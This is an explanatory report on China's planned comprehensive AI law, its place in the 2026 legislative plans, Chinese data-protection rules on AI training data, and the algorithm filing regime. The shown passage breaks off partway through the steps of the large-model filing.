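# China's planned national AI law and the areas of law it may bring together

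## What the official plans say about the law

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence. Companies that build or offer AI there must follow three general statutes: the Cybersecurity Law (2017), the Data Security Law (2021) and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021). They must also follow narrower rules that ministries have issued for individual technologies. Chambers, in *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, lists rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), on "deep synthesis" (the regulators' term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, 2023), on generative AI (2023) and on facial recognition (2025). The government has planned a general AI law since 2023. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it would speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. In the same sentence it called for better legislation on data, computing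 power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security.

Press coverage has tended to treat the two as one, so that a single coming law appears to combine all six areas. In the South China Morning Post article *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, Phoebe Zhang reported that China had confirmed for the first time that it was drawing up a "comprehensive law", and listed the six areas directly afterwards. In *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls*, published in June, Zhang (2026) connected the State Council's phrase with experts' complaints that courts face a wave of AI disputes without a unified legislative framework. In one Hangzhou case, a financial technology firm dismissed a man who checked the accuracy of AI answers, telling him that AI could replace him. The court ruled for the worker under an ordinary test for dismissals, whether there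 had been a "material change in objective circumstances".

Together, the two reports suggest a single statute with six parts. The Chinese wording allows that, but it is a rather better fit for a general law on AI alongside separate legislation on the six areas.

### Who makes Chinese law

China has three main ranks of national rules, with laws at the top. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, passes a few laws at its yearly session, and its Standing Committee, which meets throughout the year, passes most of the others. Administrative regulations rank second, and the State Council issues them on its own authority. Departmental rules rank below both and come from one or more ministries or agencies. The 2023 measures on generative AI are departmental rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services, issued with six other national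 regulators.

Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry's rules may not add to people's duties or reduce their rights without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council. Much of Chinese AI regulation therefore relies on the three general statutes for its legal basis. None of them was written specifically for AI, though an October 2025 amendment added the first AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed moving the requirements on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking legislation, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

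The State Council makes administrative regulations and also drafts most of the bills that the legislature considers. Between 2021 and 2025 it sent 60 bills to the NPC Standing Committee and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times. Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng gave those figures at a press conference on 27 May 2026, as Ji (2026) reported in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. A bill that reaches the Standing Committee typically goes through three reviews before it passes, according to Singh in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*.

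The Communist Party oversees the whole process. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) commits the committee to reporting major legislative matters to the Party's Central Committee and asking for its instructions. A general AI law would surely be a major matter, so the published plans may not yet reflect what the Party leadership has already decided or put off.

### The sentence in the State Council's plan

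The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish a legislative plan every year, and both plans for 2026 came out on 11 May. The State Council's sentence on AI is in the preface to its plan, before the numbered list of bills. Legal Daily gives the Chinese wording.

The passage opens with a general aim, to improve the governance of AI, and then makes two commitments. The first is to 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, "speed up and advance comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI". The second, after a semicolon, is to speed up improvements to legislation that safeguards AI's "common elements" (共性要素), meaning the things that all AI depends on, and that regulates "key application scenarios", meaning particular uses of AI such as driving or companionship. The six areas appear under the common elements.

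Several of these words are less specific than their English translations. The noun 立法 can mean a piece of legislation or the activity of legislating, and Chinese does not mark the plural, so "comprehensive legislation" need not be one statute. It also need not be a law in the strict sense, since the State Council's "legislative" plan covers administrative regulations as well as bills. The list of six elements ends with 等, roughly "and so on", so it may not be complete. The fourth item, 产权, means "property rights" but does not specify the kind of property. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), a full English translation, has "intellectual property rights", while MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) has "data property rights".

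It is reasonable to read all this as one framework, because both commitments appear in one sentence under one aim. "Common elements" also sounds like a drafter's term for the contents of a general law. The Civil Code, for instance, opens with a general part containing the rules that all its later books share, and an AI law could treat data or algorithms in the same way. The wording would also allow the State Council to improve the law on the six areas by writing a chapter on each into a new act.

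The wording, however, suggests that the two commitments are separate. The State Council used "speed up" twice, with a different verb each time. It will "advance" (推进) comprehensive legislation, which suits a law that does not exist yet, and "improve" or "complete" (完善) legislation in the listed areas, which suits rules already in force. MLex's summary keeps the commitments separate, with the cabinet accelerating comprehensive legislation and "also" expediting improvements in the listed areas.

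The application scenarios make it even harder to read the sentence as describing a single framework. The sentence uses the same verb for them as for the common elements, so if it places the six areas inside the general law, it also places driving and companionship there. But the rules for driving are going into a different statute. The same State Council plan includes an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Ministry of Public Security is to draft. Zhang Cong (2026) reported in the People's Daily, in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*, that the bill reached the Standing Committee on 25 August 2026 with a new safety regime for self-driving vehicles.

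The plan also includes separate projects for some of the six areas. For supply-chain security, it lists an administrative regulation on industrial and supply chains, with the Ministry of Justice and the China Law Society as drafters. Cybersecurity has two projects at a preparatory stage, a regulation on graded protection of networks and a law against cybercrime. If "property rights" includes intellectual property, that area has a revised regulation on the layout designs of computer chips, and new implementing rules for the Copyright Law are in preparation. None of these is an AI measure by title, and most would probably have been on the list anyway, but they show that the State Council did not wait for a general AI law before working on these areas. The plan names no project for data, computing power or algorithms. If the general law takes over any of the six areas in detail, these three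 seem the most likely.

### The planning ministry's two tracks

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, gave the clearest official explanation six months later. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, described the work in two parts, joined by the Chinese equivalent of "on the one hand" and "on the other".

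Wang said the government would draw together China's experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. This would establish the main framework of a system of AI laws and regulations, which Wang called its "four beams and eight pillars", a stock phrase from timber building. The government would also speed up legislation on key applications and on common elements such as data, computing power and algorithms. It would set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

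Wang's remark is much less ambiguous than the May sentence. Wang distinguished the general law from legislation on the common elements, and added the word "basic" (基础性), which suggests a law for others to build on. The remark is not conclusive, because it was one official's summary at a press conference on the five-year plan, and the NDRC may not be the body that writes the bill. But it is the latest and most explicit official statement, and it agrees with the grammar of the State Council's own sentence, so the two-track reading is the better supported of the two.

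The general law may still address the six areas. It could well state a principle on training data or a duty on algorithms and leave the detail to other instruments. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, suggested something similar in the Legal Daily interview. He said the legislation should concentrate on a top-level framework with two layers. One would commit everyone in the industry to certain social values and interests, and the other would set out who decides which questions and by what procedure. Such a law might mention all six areas but change the rules in few of them.

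Zhi said in the same interview that China's path is to legislate field by field first and pass a unified AI law once conditions are ripe. He thinks the right time depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how existing rules and supervision work in practice. He gave no date for the unified law. His priorities for the next three to five years were to free up the flow of data, algorithms and computing power, raise the legal rank of existing rules, settle who is liable for harm, and take part in international governance.

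### Where the law stands in the 2026 plans

However one reads the sentence, it appears in the preface, which gives the comprehensive legislation no drafter and no date. The main body of the State Council's plan lists 14 bills to submit to the NPC Standing Committee during the year and 24 administrative regulations to make or revise, and names the ministries that must draft each one. A reserve list names another 28 bills in preparation, from a telecommunications law to amendments on blood donation. Neither list of bills includes an AI law, and the list of regulations does not include an AI regulation.

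The legislature's plan includes AI in its lowest category. The NPC Standing Committee sorted its bills into 15 whose review would continue from earlier sessions, 19 for a first reading in 2026, and a group of "preparatory" projects. The higher grade of preparatory projects consists of 22 named laws to make or amend. The lower grade consists of untitled "legislative projects" in several broad fields: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, online abuse, and the healthy development of AI. "Relevant parties" are to continue research and drafting for these, and the committee will schedule a review "as circumstances allow" (视情).

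Drafting is therefore supposed to be under way, but the Standing Committee has not committed to considering a draft in 2026. The entry makes an act of the legislature more likely than State Council regulations, since the Standing Committee has no part in making those regulations.

Both plans leave room for bills that they do not list. The State Council's plan ends with a clause covering projects "urgently needed" to safeguard national security or to develop new productive forces, the official phrase for growth led by technology. The clause also covers anything else that the Party's Central Committee or the State Council assigns. The Standing Committee's plan has a similar clause. The committee approved that plan in principle in December 2025 and had already revised it once, on 20 April 2026. An AI bill could therefore be introduced without first appearing on either list. Bills on the numbered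 lists still have an easier route. The Road Traffic Safety Law, for example, was on both lists in May and before the legislature in August.

AI legislation was not among the year's headline priorities either. *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the English summary of the two plans by the state news agency Xinhua, covers road traffic, teachers, childcare, state-owned assets, cross-border corruption and other subjects, but not AI.

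### From 2023 to November 2026

China planned an AI law before the May 2026 sentence, and the law once had a firmer place in the plans. A few months after the release of ChatGPT, the State Council "quietly announced" that it would work toward drafting an Artificial Intelligence Law, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) put it. The State Council listed the law in its 2023 plan, among bills being prepared for the legislature, and listed it again in 2024. Zhang reports that China confirmed a comprehensive law "for the first time" in 2026. The word "comprehensive" and the amount of detail were new that year, but the intention to have a law dated from 2023.

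In 2025 the State Council dropped the law's title from its annual plan, which referred only to promoting "the legislative work for AI development", in Zhang's translation. Chambers describes the change as a pivot from a comprehensive standalone law to promoting AI's healthy development within existing law, while research into a unified solution continued. Some legislators still wanted an AI law. In June 2025 Legal Daily ran a front-page report, covered in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*, on several NPC deputies who had proposed one. The NPC Standing Committee has also kept AI legislation in its plans every year from 2024 to 2026.

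The 2026 wording draws on both phases, with "comprehensive" recalling the ambition of 2023 and "healthy development" repeating the language of the pivot. Neither the title "Artificial Intelligence Law" nor the place on the reserve list has returned. Judged by its formal place in the plan, the law was further along in 2023 than in 2026, even though the State Council's language has grown more urgent.

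Officials chose different verbs over the course of 2026, and in Chinese planning documents such choices tend to be deliberate:

- In March the NPC Standing Committee's annual report promised only to strengthen legislative research on AI and other fields. Global Times (2026) quoted a committee member, Xu Anbiao, who called AI legislation a worldwide problem that required a balance between regulating the technology and safeguarding it. Justice Minister He Rong said during the same session that the government would speed up research on AI legislation, Caixin recalled.
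- On 11 May the State Council moved from research to "speed up and advance".
- On 27 May Wu Zeng put research back in. The government would "speed up research on and advance" comprehensive AI legislation, she said, and she paired it with legislation for the low-altitude economy, which covers drones and similar aircraft.
- On 29 June the State Council devoted part of an executive meeting to AI and called for safety supervision graded by type and level of risk, and for better rules on ethics, testing and certification. A general law does not figure in the account by Wei (2026), in *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作*.

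The old title reappeared on 31 July, when the technology site ITHome reported on an NDRC press conference under a headline saying that the commission would speed up the making of the "Artificial Intelligence Law". The article, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), cites the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, on other matters: stronger monitoring of AI risks, early warning and emergency response, and attention to AI's effects on jobs and income. It includes no quotation to support the headline, so it is hard to know whether Jiang used the formal title or an editor supplied it. Wang's phrase of 3 November, "basic, comprehensive legislation", is the safer guide to how the NDRC describes the project.

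The day after Wang spoke, the leaders of the NPC Standing Committee met to decide what to put before the full committee. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) lists drafts on public-interest litigation, Antarctica, water and cross-border corruption, along with a package amending 15 laws. The only AI item was a decision to ratify the agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is a treaty matter separate from the domestic law.

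As of November 2026, the government had not published a draft of the AI law or a timetable for one. Bills normally go through three reviews, so even one that reached the Standing Committee in December would be unlikely to pass before 2027. The next formal sign should be the committee's plan for 2027, which would show whether AI has moved from the preparatory projects to the bills due for a first reading. The committee approved its 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and published it in May 2026. If it follows the same schedule, it will approve the 2027 plan in late December 2026 and publish it in May 2027.

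## Data protection and training data

Data comes first on the State Council's list of common elements, and China already has a good deal of law on it. Three texts matter most to someone who collects data, trains a model on it and runs a service. The Personal Information Protection Law protects the people the data describes. The Data Security Law covers both personal and non-personal data and deals mainly with harm to national security and the economy. The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, adds detail to both laws for online data.

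None of the three has a direct rule on whether a developer may train a model on what people have posted on the web, so the answer has to come from general provisions, most of which predate ChatGPT.

### From collecting data to running a service

Personal information is any recorded information about an identified or identifiable person. "Handling" it covers everything from collection to deletion, and a company needs a legal ground for all of it. DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a full English translation, has the list in Article 13:

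- the person's consent
- necessity for a contract with the person, or for managing staff under lawful labour rules
- necessity for a legal duty
- public health emergencies, or urgent threats to life, health or property
- news reporting and similar activities in the public interest, within a reasonable scope
- use, within a reasonable scope, of information that is already lawfully public
- other circumstances in laws or administrative regulations

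The list has no general ground of "legitimate interests", which companies commonly invoke for AI training under the European Union's data protection law.

Consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed, and a new purpose needs new consent. A company that collected users' chats to answer them therefore cannot rely on that consent to train on them. It also may not turn away users who decline, unless it needs the information to provide the service. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a recommended national standard, providers should keep records of users' authorisation and let users turn training off. If the switch is in a menu, users should be able to reach it in four clicks or fewer. An opt-out is weaker than the explicit consent that the law requires, so a careful provider would need to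 offer the opt-out and also obtain explicit consent.

Employers cannot rely on the staff-management ground for AI training either. In April 2026, there was wide debate in China over a news story about a company that had turned a departed employee into an AI "digital human" that kept working. Wu Xuan, a legal scholar at Shanghai Normal University, said that an employee's voice, face and recognisable way of speaking are all personal information, and that collecting them requires consent (钟, 2026, *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*).

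The rules are stricter for sensitive personal information, meaning information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity or safety. Examples are face scans and other biometric data, religious beliefs, medical and financial details, a person's movements, and anything about a child under 14. To use such information, a company needs a specific purpose, a real necessity, strict protective measures, and the person's "separate consent" to that particular use. For children under 14, a parent or guardian must give the consent.

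A company must also carry out an impact assessment before it handles sensitive information, makes automated decisions about people, gives personal information to another company, publishes it, sends it abroad, or handles it in any other way that has a major influence on individuals. The assessment must cover whether the purpose and method are lawful and necessary, what the risks are, and whether the safeguards match them. The company must keep the report for at least three years. Most developers of large models would need to carry out an assessment, if only because they hire outside firms to label data.

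The Data Security Law sets duties according to how much harm the data could do if misused. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) calls the top category "core national data", which relates to national security and the lifelines of the economy. The next category, "important data", could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked it or tampered with it. Ministries and regions draw up catalogues of important data. A company that holds any must appoint a security officer and a management body, assess its risks every year, and report the results to the authorities.

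Some of these duties also apply to any company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, whether or not the data is "important". Such a company needs the security officer and the management body, and it must report its plans for the data if a merger or bankruptcy could affect security. A popular chatbot would pass that threshold on its user accounts alone. Companies that handle the information of fewer than 100,000 people have had simpler notice and consent duties since 1 September 2026, according to Li in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. These simpler duties may help a small business that uses AI, but they do little for anyone scraping the web at scale.

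Data can leave the country when a developer trains on servers outside mainland China or passes users' prompts to a foreign company's model. A company can export personal information by three main routes: passing a security assessment by the CAC, getting certified by a specialist body, or signing a standard contract with the foreign recipient. The Network Data Security Management Regulations add exceptions for cases such as carrying out a contract with the person or managing staff. The Personal Information Protection Law also requires notice and separate consent. Operators of critical infrastructure, and companies above a volume that the CAC sets, must keep personal information in China unless they pass the assessment. Exporting important data always requires the assessment, but a company need not treat its data as important for this purpose until the authorities have notified it or published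 the classification.

The maximum fines differ widely:

| Breach | Highest fine for a company |
|---|---|
| Grave violations involving personal information | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue |
| Violations of the rules on core national data | 10 million yuan |
| Failure to carry out data security duties, with serious consequences or a refusal to correct | 2 million yuan |
| Violations of the scraping and training-data articles of the Regulations | 1 million yuan |

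Mishandling personal information is therefore a developer's largest financial risk. In serious cases, regulators can also fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan and ban them from senior posts. People who suffer harm can sue for compensation, and the company must prove it was not at fault. If a violation affects many people, public prosecutors and certain consumer organisations can also sue.

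### Training on public web pages

Suppose a developer's crawler copies an engineer's public blog, which includes her name, her employer and her views on local schools. This is personal information, and deleting her name would not change that, because anyone could find her by pasting a sentence from the blog into a search engine. The law exempts only anonymised information, from which nobody can identify the person or restore the removed details. The developer also needs a legal basis for the collection itself, which happens before any details are removed.

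Most of the grounds in Article 13 are easy to rule out. The developer has no contract with the engineer and no legal duty to train a model. There is no emergency, and commercial training is hard to describe as news reporting or anything similar. No law or administrative regulation has added a ground for AI training. Consent would be enough, but no developer can ask everyone who wrote the billions of pages. The remaining ground covers information that is already public, and Article 27 sets out its conditions.

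The engineer must have made the information public herself, or someone else must have done so lawfully. That rules out leaked databases, and probably much of what people post about each other. The developer must handle the information within a "reasonable scope" and stop if she clearly refuses. The developer also needs her consent if the handling has a major influence on her rights and interests. The law does not define "reasonable scope". The official English text, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), uses "reasonably processed" in Article 13, which is no more precise.

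In *Legal use of publicly available personal data in machine learning*, Wang Wanqing (2026) argues that training falls within the reasonable scope. Wang, a master's student at East China University of Political Science and Law, builds on the work of established scholars of data law. She writes that people who publish information about themselves accept the foreseeable risks, so the law can presume their consent. She also argues that training is meant to find statistical patterns across huge amounts of data, not to learn about any one person. For information that the law requires someone to publish, the usual test is whether the new use matches the original purpose. Wang admits that training may not match that purpose, but she would read the test loosely because general-purpose models serve many public goals.

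The argument from presumed consent is rather weak, because someone who started a blog in 2012 could foresee readers and search engines, but hardly a language model. Wang concedes later in the article that training changes the purpose, scope and method of handling the information, so the context in which the person first disclosed it may no longer apply. Under her loose reading, the purpose test would exclude almost nothing, because a general-purpose model can serve almost any purpose.

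The statistical argument is better because it is about harm. A model that learns grammar and some facts about schools from the blog has little effect on the engineer. But Wang also reports complaints that ChatGPT reproduced text very close to users' earlier blog and social media posts. If a model can output the engineer's employer and opinions to anyone who types her name, the effect on her could be serious. So whether the scraping was lawful may depend partly on what the finished model can output, which the developer cannot fully know when it collects the data.

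Her right to refuse is the condition that works worst in practice. A company must tell people what it will do with their information, but it can do so by publishing its rules, without contacting anyone. To refuse, the engineer would have to find out which developers had copied her blog and then write to each of them. In July 2025 a user complained that an AI search function in WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had produced a "personal résumé" of them from their name. The complaint was unsuccessful, according to Wang, and Tencent replied that the function used only public information. People can see what a search function produces about them, but someone whose page went into a training set would normally see no sign of it.

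Refusals that come after training are also difficult to carry out. The law gives people a right to deletion in several circumstances, such as when a company has handled their information unlawfully. If deletion is technically hard, the company must stop handling the information except to store and secure it. This is workable for a dataset, but for a trained model it might mean switching the model off. The law does not settle whether a model's parameters count as personal information.

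Suppose the engineer has also written about her diabetes. Article 29 requires separate consent for medical information. But Article 13 waives consent when a company relies on a legal ground other than consent, and the Regulations list separate consent among the duties of companies that rely on consent. Read literally, these rules would let the developer use the diabetes post without asking her. Wang takes the stricter view that developers should avoid sensitive information even when it is public, and should get separate consent where a medical or financial model really needs it. This view is safer because Article 27 requires consent when the effect on the person is major, as it often will be with health information.

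So a developer has a defensible legal ground for using ordinary information that people have posted about themselves, provided it filters the data well and respects refusals. That ground is weaker for information that others have published about them. The developer should assume that it needs consent to use sensitive information, which in practice means filtering that information out.

### The training-data article and the standards

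Article 7 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI covers training data. It applies to pre-training, which gives a model general knowledge, and to fine-tuning, which adapts it to particular fields or tasks. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and take effective steps to improve the data's quality, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. They must also comply with the three general statutes and regulators' other requirements. They may use personal information only with consent or in "any other circumstances provided for in laws or administrative regulations", according to the English text on the legal database CYRILLA.

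That last clause leads back to Article 13. The CAC could not have added a new ground anyway, because the Personal Information Protection Law allows only laws and administrative regulations to do so, and the Interim Measures are departmental rules. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* notes that the Measures also exclude research, as well as business uses that do not directly serve the public. A laboratory that trains a model and never releases it is therefore outside Article 7, but it is still subject to the Personal Information Protection Law.

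The State Council had the power to add a ground when it issued the Network Data Security Management Regulations in 2024, but did not. Latham & Watkins' *China Clarifies Privacy and Data Security Requirements* notes that the Regulations cover scraping and AI training, which only interim rules had covered before. Under two short articles, anyone who scrapes must first assess the effect on the website's service and must not disrupt it, and providers of generative AI must manage the security of their training data. Another article, which probably has more practical effect, requires a company to delete or anonymise personal information that its crawler unavoidably collects if the information is unnecessary or was collected without the required consent. A language model may not need the engineer's name, in which case the company would have to delete or anonymise it.

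The most detailed rules are in technical standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company helped draft it. Developers must record the address of every website they use and reject any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes infringements of personal information rights. They must not collect data that others have clearly refused to make available. The Basic Safety Requirements give as examples data restricted by a website's robots file, which specifies what crawlers may copy, and data that a person has refused to authorise for collection. A blogger on a large platform does not control its robots file, so only the platform can use this easier way to refuse.

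The specification contradicts itself on the legal ground for using personal information. Its requirement for pre-training data follows Article 7 in allowing consent or another lawful circumstance. In the test for that requirement, however, the assessor checks for records of each person's authorisation, and a developer fails the data-collection test if any expected result is missing. A developer that relied on Article 27 would therefore fail the test despite meeting the requirement. The rule for fine-tuning data is stricter, since any personal information that remains after filtering needs the person's authorisation.

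The English translation of the Basic Safety Requirements may give an even stricter impression, because it requires consent "and" compliance with other legal circumstances. The Chinese specification uses 或 ("or"), so the "and" appears to be a translation error. Lawyers still tend to advise caution. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025), an overview by the lawyer Barbara Li, lists consent before training on personal data among developers' duties under the general statutes and does not discuss Article 27.

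Both standards are recommendations, but regulators use such standards to judge whether companies comply, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The translators of the Basic Safety Requirements at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) question how far the stricter parts can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

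### Enforcement

In the clearest known case, the cyber police announced in September 2025 that a company selling training data for AI models had handled face data and other sensitive biometric information without the required impact assessment. They had found the violation during a yearly enforcement campaign. According to 钟, the local police imposed an administrative penalty and ordered the company to correct the violation. MLex's *Chinese tech firm supplying AI training data penalized for personal-data violations* (2025) adds that the authorities did not name the company, which supplied outside clients.

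The case confirms that the law applies to companies that supply data to model developers, as well as to the developers themselves. It does little to clarify when training is lawful, because the published violation was a missing assessment, which an inspector can establish by asking for the document. A ruling on whether the company had a valid legal basis for using the faces would have been harder to reach but more useful to others.

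Enforcement broadened in 2026. In April the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, with training data governance among its targets, and in June it opened a public platform for complaints about AI. Legal 500 reports both but gives no example of a penalty over training data. According to Li, financial regulators were drafting guidelines in the summer of 2026 that would prohibit banks and insurers from using personal information as training data.

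### Increasing the supply of data

The government also wants developers to have much more data. On 8 June 2026 it released the final version of a plan to build "high-quality industrial datasets", after a week of public comment on a draft in April. CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) describes data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, especially for systems that act in the physical world, such as robots.

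The April draft defined these datasets as collections of industry data that developers can use directly to train models and that measurably improve the results. It set out six programmes: expanding supply, improving data labelling, raising quality, putting datasets to use, providing management services and creating economic value. It aimed to have, by the end of 2028, datasets in key fields that had proved useful in real applications, along with specialist companies, trained staff, standards and tools. The draft's opening section gave no figures for these goals, so it may be hard to tell in 2028 whether the plan has succeeded.

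The plan need not conflict with data protection. Sensor readings from a steel mill are not personal information, so the mill can share them without anyone's consent. If they revealed enough about a key industry, they could still count as important data and be subject to the Data Security Law's duties. The conflict is greater for general-purpose language models, which learn largely from what people write. The State Council's call for better data legislation could mean stronger protection for those people or easier access for developers, and the plan suggests that officials see access as a pressing need.

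### A clear rule on training data

Legal scholars broadly agree that current law is too vague. Wu Xuan, who has surveyed training data compliance, told Procuratorate Daily that the three main problems are the legal basis for obtaining the data, the overlap of personal information rights with intellectual property, and poor data quality. In the same article, Liu Yanhong, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, called for AI legislation to set clear limits on how developers may obtain, process and use training data, but did not specify what those limits should be.

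Wang, who is more specific, would in principle let developers train on public personal information, with looser rules for public figures' data and much stricter ones for sensitive data. In return, developers would have to publish a general account of how they use public personal data, tell users when training data may relate to them, and keep full records of sources for regulators to inspect. They would also have to provide a complaints channel and act when people refuse to have their data used. She draws on the European Union's template for summaries of training content and on a California disclosure law that took effect in January 2026.

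A rule like this could take effect in at least two ways. The general AI law, or a State Council regulation, could make training a lawful circumstance under the last item of Article 13 without amending the Personal Information Protection Law. The CAC could act sooner, because Article 62 of that law already requires it to write special personal information rules for AI. It could use them to explain what "reasonable scope" means for training, but it could not create a new ground. Only the first method would give developers real security, because a court might disagree with the CAC's interpretation.

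Giving developers that security would leave the people whose data they use with less protection. At present, a developer that scrapes the engineer's blog bears the legal risk. If she can show harm, the developer has to prove that it was not at fault. If the law made training lawful in itself, she would lose most of her claim over the copying and would have to wait until a model revealed something about her. It would also be up to her to refuse, and she would have to do so before training, because removing one person's data from a finished model is difficult.

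Wang's disclosures would be of limited help to the engineer. The notice to users would come through user agreements, privacy policies and pop-up messages, which reach only people who use the service. If she had never opened an account with the developer, she would have only the general description on its website, which would not show whether her blog was in the training data.

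## Algorithm oversight

China regulates algorithms mainly through four sets of departmental rules. The CAC issued each set jointly with other ministries after a new kind of product had spread: in turn, recommendation feeds, deepfakes, chatbots, and AI-generated content in general. Each set added duties and left the earlier rules in force, so a chatbot that anyone in China can use is now subject to all four. Its provider must also follow the Personal Information Protection Law if the system makes decisions about people. There have also been separate rules on ethics review since 2026.

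### Four sets of rules

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. By the late 2010s, platforms had widely adopted personalised feeds that users had little control over, according to Legal 500. The provisions bind any company that uses algorithms to provide information to users in mainland China. Their definition, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, covers algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions.

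Companies must tell users about the algorithm and publish its purpose and basic workings. Users must be able to turn recommendations off, or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics, and to delete the tags the company has attached to them. *算法推荐终于可关闭，中国规定开世界先河*, a commentary from the time, called the off switch a world first. Sellers may not use people's shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and platforms that dispatch work, such as food delivery apps, must protect workers' pay and rest. The drafters removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final version, so the explicit protection against discrimination mostly covers prices and other terms of sale. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is very little for a large platform, and regulators can impose them only in serious cases or when a company refuses to correct the problem.

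The provisions on deep synthesis took effect next, on 10 January 2023, after face-swapping and voice cloning had made it easy to impersonate people. They bind the companies that offer deep synthesis services, the "technical supporters" that supply the underlying technology, and users. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as included in AGORA, a database of AI laws, require providers to verify users' real identities and to review both what users enter and what the system produces. If a tool can edit faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice they are editing and get that person's separate consent.

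App stores must check that deep-synthesis services have completed their filings and security assessments, and can remove those that have not. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of the law firm Han Kun (*生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 2023). The store's operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits required in China and referred them to the deep-synthesis provisions.

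The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final text on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Measures took effect on 15 August and bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Earlier rules dealt with how companies select and fake content, but barely covered how a model learns or what happens when it produces false or unlawful text for millions of people. Besides the duties on training data, providers must prevent unlawful and discriminatory output, handle complaints, correct problems and protect minors. Article 9 makes them legally responsible as producers of online content, so they cannot easily argue that they only passed on what a user asked for.

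The labelling measures date from 7 March 2025 and took effect on 1 September that year. Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the issuers as the CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the broadcasting regulator. The measures bind the services that generate content, the platforms that distribute it and the users who post it. All three earlier sets of rules required some labelling, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* notes, but companies had no common format to follow.

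### The two filings for a public chatbot

A public chatbot may need two filings, one for its algorithm and one for the service. Both apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The CAC's definition of that phrase covers forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming, mini-programs and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people for specific activities. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao say in *企业如何正确认识算法备案？* that regulators read it broadly, and they advise companies to assume that any information service for the public may qualify.

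The 2022 provisions require the algorithm filing, which the provider must submit through the CAC's online system within ten working days of launching the service. The Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two stages. The company first registers itself and then, once officials have approved its details, registers the algorithm and the products that use it. It submits a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.

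Under the provisions, the national CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it grants the filing and publishes it with a number, which the company must display on its website or app. If they are incomplete, it refuses and explains why. Regulators can inspect the algorithm separately. The public can read a short description of the algorithm's principles, operation, uses and purpose. The CAC releases deep-synthesis filings in batches, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* reports 487 algorithms in the August 2024 batch.

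The service filing is much more demanding, though it has less text behind it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires only a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. Regulators seem to have developed the assessment into a filing of its own, which officials often call "large model filing". The Guangzhou guide sets out these steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and obtains the form.
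2. It prepares the documents, which include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests the model itself and creates accounts for the regulator, some with its content filters switched on and some with them off.
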